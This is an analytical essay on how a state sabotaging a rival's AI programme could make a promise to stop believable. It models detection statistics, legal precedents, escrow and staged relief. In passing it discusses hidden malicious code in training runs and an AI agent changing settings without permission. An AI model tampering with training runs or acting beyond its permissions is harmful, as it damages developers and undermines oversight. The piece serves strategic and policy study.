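The United States already slows Chinese AI openly, by restricting exports of advanced chips. Chinese companies could get around the restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued a rule against this that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, from which chips might be diverted.

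A Chinese developer that suspects American sabotage might consider giving up fully automated AI research. It should expect the controls to continue whatever it does, because in its announcement BIS (2026) explained the rule as a way to stop companies circumventing existing restrictions and named no concession that would end it. This makes s_d equal to s_c in the condition for a target facing two punishments, so the controls give the developer no more reason to concede than the apartheid sanctions gave South Africa to give up its nuclear programme.

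The controls may also make the promise to stop sabotage harder to believe, because they suggest that Washington wants to slow Chinese AI in general, not just particular dangerous projects. But a government that can slow its rival legally has less need to do so secretly, so it might find the promise easier to keep. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

*Superintelligence Strategy* has the same mixture of aims. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, summarises it as deterrence, preventing the uncontrolled spread of advanced chips, and making sure others don't reach superintelligence first. A government that followed all this advice would be withholding chips from its rival and trying to outpace it, while asking the rival to believe that sabotage will end once the rival stops seeking dominance.

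Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to get inspections. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because the saboteur needs the inspections to know when the threat is justified. He thinks a state might have to threaten assets unconnected with dangerous AI to get inspectors in. A developer that had shelved its riskiest work could then still be punished for refusing to let foreigners examine its computers.

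The developer may also have more than one saboteur to satisfy. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't otherwise compete. Mueller mentions that AI companies might attack their commercial rivals. If a developer has three suspects and thinks each is 80 per cent likely to stop after a concession, the chance that all three stop is only 51 per cent. To be 70 per cent confident that all three will stop, it would need to be 89 per cent confident in each. These figures assume that the three decide independently. An agreement between the great powers might restrain the others, or it might make a country outside it more determined to act alone.

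### What the MAIM debate says about stopping

The argument over MAIM since March 2025 has mostly been about the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Mueller, Mazarr and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman that halting AI development would leave a state essentially as badly off as a MAIM attack would, because it loses the programme either way. If so, c would equal H in the compliance condition, and even a perfectly believable promise would not be enough.

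Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that insists on racing. If other states tie their threats to the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, the developer has a reason to choose safer ones. The developer must also divert resources from research to protecting itself.

The point about safer methods also implies, though Hendrycks and Khoja do not say so, that complying may make sense. A developer loses much less by giving up one method than by giving up its whole programme, so c may be far below H. But complying makes sense only if the saboteur then leaves the rest of the programme alone. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer to RAND therefore makes a promise to stop more important, but they don't discuss one.

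They also argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a developer whoever is responsible. This holds for the threat, since a developer may well abandon a project it expects somebody to ruin, but a promise to stop the sabotage works only if the developer knows who is making it.

Most of the critics do not address assurance either. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states could see one another's progress, attribute attacks or make believable threats. Arnold focuses on observation and asks for clear thresholds. Neither essay considers whether sabotage would end once the developer complied. Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, which cover the red line, the threat and the target's calculations, but not a promise to hold back if the target complies. He does call for research on "credible assurances for benefits sharing", but these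 are promises to reward the target.

Delaney estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that the United States would back down if China was already attacking American AI projects to avoid being disempowered. He lists several reasons why it might not, such as hawks prevailing in Washington or officials thinking that China was bluffing. He doesn't list the fear that the attacks would continue after the United States backed down.

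When these writers discuss reassurance, they mostly mean reassurance from the developer. Delaney asks whether the United States could convince China that it would not use superintelligence to force regime change there. Mueller cites Pauly's work on the assurance dilemma but writes about how a leading AI power could make attacking it less attractive. Such promises might remove a motive for sabotage, but they give the developer no information about what the saboteur will do after a concession.

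Mazarr comes closest, proposing as an alternative to MAIM that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. He thinks the two countries trust each other too little for such promises to solve the problem alone, and sees them as a base for further measures. But both governments would renounce these attacks altogether, whereas MAIM requires a conditional promise.

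### How long silence takes to persuade

Suppose that a rival has let it be known, by whatever means, that it will stop. The developer can look for evidence in its own failures. Let unexplained failures arrive at random at an average rate of a per month without sabotage, and a + s per month with it. When m failures are expected, the probability of seeing exactly k is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. Putting in m = at for a campaign that has stopped and m = (a + s)t for one that continues, and dividing one result by the other, shows how strongly k failures in t months favour "stopped":

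e^(st) × (a/(a + s))^k

The developer multiplies its earlier odds by this number. The odds rise as time passes and fall with each failure. If a and s are both 1, each month multiplies the odds by 2.7 and each failure halves them.

A developer that is 20 per cent confident that the sabotage has stopped puts the odds at 1 to 4. To become 80 per cent confident, or 4 to 1, it needs evidence that multiplies those odds by 16. The table shows how long collecting that evidence takes if the number of failures is typical of an unsabotaged project.

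| Ordinary unexplained failures per month (a) | Months needed if sabotage would add 1 failure a month | Months needed if it would add 1 every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 29 |
| 3 | 20 | 74 |
| 6 | 37 | 140 |

With no ordinary failures, the developer can quickly tell whether the sabotage has stopped, and a single failure proves that it is continuing. With one ordinary failure a month, the developer needs nine months. The right-hand column shows that halving the rate of attack more than triples the time the developer needs, except where there are no ordinary failures to mask the attacks.

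How confident the developer can be also depends on luck. In the nine-month case, the developer should expect nine failures if the sabotage has stopped, but about one time in five it will have 12 or more by chance. Twelve failures would leave it only 33 per cent confident that the sabotage has stopped, while six would leave it 97 per cent confident.

Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025. A rival that close could overtake a developer that paused its most advanced work for nine months to see whether the sabotage had ended.

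The calculation understates the developer's ability to detect sabotage because engineers can also study how a machine failed, and one clear trace of an intruder might outweigh months of statistics. But it also assumes that the developer knows a and s and that neither changes, which makes detection look easier than it is. Suppose a rises from 1 to 2 after the settlement because the developer has installed new equipment. The developer will then see two failures a month, the same number it would have seen if it had kept the old equipment and the sabotage had continued.

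### How often training runs fail

Large training runs are often interrupted. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. It traced roughly 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Companies have since built much larger clusters. If the rate of interruptions per chip were still the same, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour.

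Most of these failures would not count towards a, which includes only those that engineers can't explain. But when failures are frequent, even a small unexplained share can matter. Meta's rate was about 230 interruptions a month. If its engineers had failed to explain one in a hundred, a would have been 2.3, and a developer with that rate would need about 16 months to go from 20 to 80 per cent confidence.

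Some faults don't stop the training run. A chip can return a wrong answer without any error message, and subtle sabotage might look roughly the same. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes a system that automatically repeats any suspicious training step. It repeated about 0.25 per cent of the steps, and only about 6 per cent of those repeats revealed hardware corruption. Most of the alarms were therefore false, but such checks still help the developer by explaining or dismissing an oddity in minutes.

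A saboteur might also weaken a model without breaking it. Abecassis thinks developers would plausibly notice interference during pretraining, when they track performance meticulously, and could return to an earlier saved version. Pretraining loss should help, since Kaplan notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be. A model that fell short of the forecast would be a warning. Damage during reinforcement learning would not show up in pretraining loss, and it would be harder to distinguish from an experiment that had gone badly for ordinary reasons.

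A company could also confuse its own AI agents' actions with sabotage. The agents now do much of the work on its systems, and one that changed a setting without permission could leave traces similar to an intruder's.

### A pause or a change of mind?

Even a long silence shows only that nobody has attacked recently. The formula compares a saboteur that has stopped with one that is continuing at a steady rate, and leaves out one that is waiting. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has stopped for good, a 20 per cent chance that it has paused, and a 60 per cent chance that it is still attacking. Enough silence will rule out that the rival is still attacking. The other two possibilities will then stand at 50 per cent each, and further silence won't help the developer tell them apart until a waiting rival would have attacked.

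A rival that fears superintelligence has good reason to save sabotage for a project that is close to achieving it, since sabotaging an ordinary commercial model may not be worth the risk of exposure. A developer that trains ordinary models for two years without noticing any sabotage therefore learns little about what the rival would do to a project close to superintelligence.

A lack of failures is even weaker evidence that the rival has stopped if the developer has closed the project, because nothing is running that could fail. The failure rate would be zero whether or not the rival meant to keep its promise, so the odds that it did are unchanged. A complete concession therefore removes much of the rival's motive for sabotage but leaves the developer unable to check the promise. After a partial concession, the developer can still test the promise on its remaining training runs, though the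 rival still has a reason to delay them.

Silence also does not show that the rival has given up its access. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI, and that military cyber units routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology, even when the stakes are low. A state might also stay to look for cheating, a task that Mossad took on in Iran. If the developer found the intruder, it could not easily tell whether the intruder was there to watch, to steal or to attack later.

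Doubts about past tampering can also outlast the campaign. Delaney suggests that China might hide malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then be unable to trust its own models for sensitive work. A promise to stop the sabotage would not establish whether a model trained during the campaign had been tampered with, so the developer would have to examine or retrain it. If the claim had been a bluff, the saboteur could try to end the harm by admitting the bluff, but the developer would have little reason to believe the admission.

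## What could make the promise believable without a public admission?

After a year without apparent sabotage, a developer still can't tell whether its rival has stopped for good or is only waiting, so a rival that wants to be believed has to offer more than a pause in attacks. It could publicly confess and promise to stop, but a confession invites retaliation and claims for damages. The table compares seven ways to support the promise without a public confession.

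| Device | Doubt it addresses | What it costs the coercer | How the target could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual pledge without admission | What would count as a breach | No secrecy, but some freedom to threaten | Only by watching for new failures |
| Private acknowledgement of the terms | Who is promising, and what would end the sabotage | The target could leak it | The coercer announces a pause and keeps to it |
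| Third party that judges or holds evidence | Who decides whether a new failure breaks the promise | An outsider may learn secrets | The third party shares its findings |
| Narrow demands met in stages | Whether more demands will follow | Some leverage at each stage | Relief arrives on time or doesn't |
| Disclosing or repairing weaknesses | Whether the coercer can still get in | Tools, and often a source of intelligence | Engineers confirm the weakness and fix it |
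| Tools that expire | Whether old tools will go on working | Little, if it has replacements | Only by examining the code |
| Open benefits the coercer would forfeit | Whether it has a reason to keep its word | The freedom to cheat without losing them | Trade and licensing records |

### A pledge that binds both sides

Two governments could promise not to damage each other's AI projects without saying whether either had ever done so. The Nkomati Accord and the 2015 understanding between the United States and China on commercial hacking both took this form. The same two countries have since made a promise of this kind about AI. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent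 described it, the promise covers future operations and does not address what either country's armed forces do now.

A pledge lets the target know what would count as a breach, which a suspect cannot do by denying everything. It reveals no secrets, but a promise never to sabotage AI projects would give up the threat on which MAIM depends. The pledge would therefore have to cover only projects that stay within agreed limits, such as a ban on fully automated AI research. Both governments would understand what might happen to other projects without writing it down.

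A state that means to cheat can sign such a pledge as easily as one that doesn't, so the signature alone is weak evidence.

### Cessation and non-repetition in law

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under Article 30, a state responsible for a wrongful act must stop it if it is continuing and, if circumstances require, offer assurances and guarantees that it won't happen again. The United Nations' *Article 30. Cessation and non-repetition* explains that the duty to stop also covers a series of breaches that may be repeated, which fits a sabotage campaign. Assurances are usually verbal, while guarantees involve something more, such as preventive measures.

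These legal duties fall on "the State responsible", so a government that offers an assurance of non-repetition under Article 30 implies that it carried out the sabotage. Article 31 then requires it to make reparation. A government that denies the sabotage cannot offer the assurance in that form.

A government that does not publicly admit sabotage can still make a new promise about its future conduct, restate a rule that already binds everyone, or take preventive measures that would make sense whether or not it was guilty. During the Boer War, after the British navy had seized two German ships, Germany asked Britain to instruct its commanders to leave alone any German merchant ships that were away from the war zone. A government today could similarly order its agencies and contractors to keep out of a rival's AI laboratories. The order would make it harder for the government to blame disobedient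 officers later, which is what South Africa did, but the rival could not know whether a secret order contradicted it.

In the *LaGrand* case, Germany sued the United States for failing to tell German prisoners that they could contact their consulate, and asked for assurances that this would not happen again. The International Court of Justice ruled that an American commitment to carry out specific measures met Germany's request for a general assurance. But the United States had already admitted the failure and apologised. Its officials could also describe their programme openly, but they could not describe a spy agency's restraint in the same way.

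A state might instead try to justify the sabotage as a countermeasure. Under international law, countermeasures let a wronged state suspend some of its own obligations to make the wrongdoer comply. The *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Intentionally Wrongful Acts* require the state to end its countermeasures once the other side complies, which is a form of coercive assurance. But they also require the state to give notice first, except in urgent cases, and doing so would identify it as the saboteur. A countermeasure must also respond to a breach of international law, and no treaty forbids a country to build superintelligence.

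A pledge also needs the right duration. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand in 1985, France agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific island for three years, but let them leave early. New Zealand asked an arbitral tribunal to order their return. The tribunal held that France no longer had to return them because the three years had already run out. Similarly, a target that accepts a one-year pledge could be unable to enforce it once the year ends, even if the pledge was broken earlier.

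### How Washington paid Iran without admitting fault

Governments have long settled disputes without agreeing on who was to blame. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. President Reagan announced that the United States would offer the families *ex gratia* payments, made as a favour rather than a debt. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice in May 1989. The Justice Department advised in *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements with Foreign Countries* (1989) that a standing fund for settling lawsuits could supply the money.

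The governments signed their settlement in February 1996. Under the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States paid $131.8 million to settle this and some other claims, including $61.8 million for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims. The United States recognised the incident as "a terrible human tragedy" and expressed deep regret over the loss of life, but the agreement assigns no fault. Iran gave up its claims in return. The agreement could not be used as a legal precedent or for any purpose except carrying out its terms. The International Court of Justice (1996) then removed the case from its list at both governments' request, without ruling on who was in the right.

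A saboteur has to avoid admitting the act itself, as well as any legal fault. The United States never denied shooting down the aircraft, and in International Court of Justice filings it defended the decision as a response to an unidentified plane that ignored warnings. Everyone already knew who had fired, so the settlement only had to leave open whether the United States had broken the law. If a government denied wrecking a rival's training runs and then paid for the damage, most people would take the payment as a confession.

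Two rivals could get around this by both paying into a fund that compensates developers in either country for serious unexplained damage, whoever caused it. Ordinary no-fault insurance works similarly. To avoid compensating developers for their own mistakes, the fund would need a lot of information about their failures.

The Flight 655 settlement also contained no promise about future conduct. The release of claims may be its most useful part for a saboteur. If the target gives up its claims first, the saboteur has less to fear from the truth and may speak more frankly in private.

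### A private word about the terms

In a private acknowledgement, an envoy could say only that his government can ensure that certain facilities have no more trouble, and name what it wants in return. He would not have to say what happened, who ordered it or how it was done. The target would then know whose promise it is relying on and what would satisfy that government, the two things denial obscures most.

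Carson notes in Good Authority that governments often dismiss private messages as cheap talk, but they can carry weight, especially when leaders deliver them face to face. He also gives a reason not to rely on gestures alone. During the Vietnam War, President Nixon moved aircraft to simulate a nuclear alert and pressure Moscow, but historians have found little evidence that the Soviets believed the signal or even understood it. A saboteur that stops its attacks without sending a message could be misunderstood in the same way.

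The target would want proof that the envoy speaks for whoever controls the sabotage. The envoy could tell the target about a pause before it happens, or mention a detail of an old failure that only the saboteur would know. The detail would be more convincing, but it would also give the target something to leak. The coercer could call a leaked record a forgery, as General Viljoen did with the Gorongosa documents. The target also has reasons to keep quiet, since a leak would reveal that it gave in and might end the relief it was getting.

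### Somebody to decide what went wrong

Even a sincere bargain can collapse when a machine breaks and nobody knows why. South Africa and Mozambique left such questions to a commission of their own officials. An outside investigator would be harder for either side to control, but it would need access to the damaged systems, which a developer might not want to show anyone. The coercer would worry that the inquiry might also uncover its earlier operations.

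Investigators also make mistakes. Suppose a developer has ten unexplained but innocent failures a year, and the investigator wrongly blames the rival for one in twenty of them. The chance of at least one false finding that year is then 40 per cent. If a single finding ended the bargain, the bargain would often end by mistake, so a doubtful finding should perhaps delay the next stage of relief instead.

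A third party can also hold something that one side would lose by cheating. The target could deposit evidence of past sabotage with a neutral government, which would publish it if the attacks resumed. Alternatively, the two sides could deposit money. The Iran-US Claims Tribunal, which settles disputes left over from the 1979 revolution, has handled payments between two governments that deeply distrust each other. In 1990 the governments asked the tribunal to record one settlement immediately but wait until 15 September to notify the escrow agent, the neutral holder of the money. In another case, according to tribunal records, claimants received $3.15 million from an existing security account set up for that purpose.

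The escrow agent only had to wait for a notice, but an agent that released money each quarter unless there had been sabotage would need someone to decide whether there had been any.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). This might help make the promise believable. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. Officials did not say publicly who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert. Christopher LaRoche has argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria,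 one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

For a bargain over sabotage, the channel would have to carry questions as well as warnings. A government can volunteer that its own model is in trouble, but a developer with a ruined training run needs to ask whether the other side was responsible. The suspect will deny it, but its answer would still be useful if it came with evidence, such as a warning that other companies had reported the same hardware fault. A channel like this reveals little about past operations, and the developer can at least check the technical information it receives.

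### Relief in instalments

Large, vague demands make a target fear that more will follow. A demand to pause one named training programme for three months, with a stated reward, is much easier to satisfy and to check. The coercer has to give up some pressure at each stage, including pressure it might have wanted for other purposes. This approach, like Pauly's remedy of disentangling demands, works only if the coercer doesn't attach new conditions to a reward the target has already earned.

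The relief has to be something the target wants. Washington might offer a Chinese developer licences for more chips, but AsiaOne reported that Bessent told CNBC there had been few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. With so few orders, more licences would be worth little. Officials may also refuse to offer the most valuable relief. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington kept chip controls out of the discussion when it proposed the incident alerts.

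Open benefits, such as trade or cooperation, give the coercer a reason to restrain itself if the target would end them after a new attack. This reason doesn't depend on the coercer's honesty. The United States and China have proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods, mostly farm products and consumer goods, and Trump and Xi may settle them in Miami in mid-December. Both countries would lose something if the cuts were withdrawn.

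Such benefits are easy to see, but the target may find it hard to use them to enforce the promise. If it suspected sabotage, it would have to cancel the cuts without proof, hurting its own consumers and exporters. If it cancelled them over an unrelated quarrel, the coercer would lose its reason to keep the promise. Cheaper consumer goods also might not matter much to a government that thinks it is in a race for superintelligence.

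### Giving up the means

Of the seven devices, disclosing a weakness gives the target the best evidence, because its engineers can find the flaw and repair it. In *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, Neuman and Poznansky (2016) propose that a state privately reveal an undiscovered flaw in a rival's systems along with its demands. Because the rival can then fix the flaw, the state gives up a weapon that took time and skill to prepare. The state also needn't confess, since knowing about a flaw doesn't prove that the state used it.

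Neuman and Poznansky treat such a disclosure mainly as a threat. The rival learns that the state is skilled and can assume that the state's remaining tools are at least as damaging as the one it gave away. They add that a disclosure without a threat may look like an act of good faith and lead to cooperation. A target of sabotage would probably conclude both that one way in is closed and that others are open.

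The coercer may lose more than it intended by disclosing the flaw, because several of its tools can depend on it. In *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, Lonergan and Poznansky (2023) point out that states which use such flaws for coercion may no longer be able to use them to gather intelligence. This matters a good deal in an AI bargain, where the coercer may depend on spying to tell whether the developer has really paused.

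An expiry date in a sabotage tool offers less assurance than it seems to. Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died* traces Stuxnet's expiry date to a number in the virus's settings that stands for 24 June 2012. After that date, Stuxnet stopped copying itself to USB sticks, but the code still ran, according to Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012). Eric Byres, a security specialist, told TechNewsWorld that the virus was "more like neutered, rather than dead", because a copy already inside a centrifuge plant would keep doing damage.

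The date on which Stuxnet was set to stop spreading was probably not meant to reassure Iran. SecurityWeek's *After Stuxnet Dies, Iran's State Media Calls it Failure* reports that Costin Raiu of the security company Kaspersky thought the attackers planned to have retired or replaced the virus by then. The history of an earlier version supports his view, because that version was due to stop spreading on 4 July 2009 and its successor was already spreading on 23 June.

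A target can't check an expiry date until it has captured the code, and by then it can usually defend itself. Attackers may also remove the code before anyone can study it. Soon after researchers discovered Flame, a related spying program, its controllers ordered it to erase all traces of itself, including the evidence that would have shown Iran what the program was and where it had been. An expiry date would therefore reassure a target only if somebody it trusted could examine the tool, and even then the coercer could have built another.

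### A year's pause, worked through

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to pause its most advanced training programme for a year. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. As in the earlier example, the developer would lose 5 by pausing and 10 from further sabotage, and the chance of sabotage after defiance (p_d) is 0.8. The developer gains by pausing only if it puts the chance of sabotage after compliance (p_c) below 0.3. Its initial estimate is 0.6.

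The developer fears three things. There is a 40 per cent chance that the rival will deliberately continue its attacks. If it doesn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that it will resume them by mistake, perhaps because it takes a harmless new data centre for a secret project. If neither happens, there is a 17 per cent chance that somebody else will attack. The probability that the developer avoids all three is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.83, or about 0.4, so p_c is about 0.6.

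The rival offers a mutual pledge, a joint incident channel and relief in four quarterly stages. At each stage, it approves some chip licences and the two countries cut tariffs on a batch of goods. The table shows one way the developer's estimate could fall, with each row adding to the one above.

| Arrangement | Rival continues on purpose | Rival restarts by mistake | Somebody else attacks | p_c |
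|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Mutual pledge | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Incident channel | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Staged relief and shared tariff cuts | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Rival restrains its allies and agencies | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The pledge does little because it is easy to break. The channel halves the risk of a mistake, assuming both governments staff it and answer questions. The staged relief accounts for most of the fall in p_c, but only if it arrives on time and the rival would mind losing the tariff cuts. Even then, p_c is 0.37, which is too high. To bring it below 0.3, the rival would also have to show that it can restrain its allies, for example by getting them to sign the pledge.

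The relief also makes the problem easier by reducing the developer's net loss from pausing. If the relief is worth 1 to the developer, that loss falls from 5 to 4, and the limit on p_c rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The three devices in the rival's offer would then be enough.

The developer has to decide before any relief has arrived, when it still puts p_c at about 0.51. If the harm from sabotage is spread evenly over the year, a quarter's worth is 2.5, and the developer will accept a first stage that costs up to about 0.7. That is less than an equal quarter of the total cost, which would be 1.25, so the rival should ask for less in the first quarter than in the later ones or give some relief in advance. The developer can't simply wait for evidence from its own machines, because with one ordinary failure a month it could need nine months to become confident.

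The promise becomes harder to believe towards the end of the year, because the saboteur has less left to lose. Suppose the saboteur from the earlier example, which gains 2 a month by cheating on a bargain worth 60, receives the 60 evenly over twelve months. At the start, a monthly chance of discovery of about 3 per cent is enough to restrain it. With three months left, it stands to lose only 15, so the chance has to be about 13 per cent. In the last month it has to be 40 per cent. Benefits that continue after the pause would keep the saboteur's stake from shrinking in this way.

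The rival could also give up its access to the developer's systems. Suppose this cut p_c from 0.27 to 0.10 but also cut p_d from 0.8 to 0.4, because the rival would then struggle to punish a developer that secretly restarted the programme. The gap would shrink from 0.53 to 0.30. By complying, the developer would then reduce the expected harm by only 3 but lose 5, so it would do better to accept the disclosures and cheat.

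A partial surrender might avoid this. If the rival disclosed only weaknesses in the ordinary projects that the developer was keeping, p_c might fall to 0.20 and p_d to 0.75, which would widen the gap slightly to 0.55. Such a limited disclosure may be impossible where the same company runs both kinds of project on the same systems. In that case, the rival could give up all its access only if it had something else to withhold if the developer cheated. On these numbers, the relief would have to be worth more than 2 to the developer, and the developer would have to be sure of losing it if it cheated.
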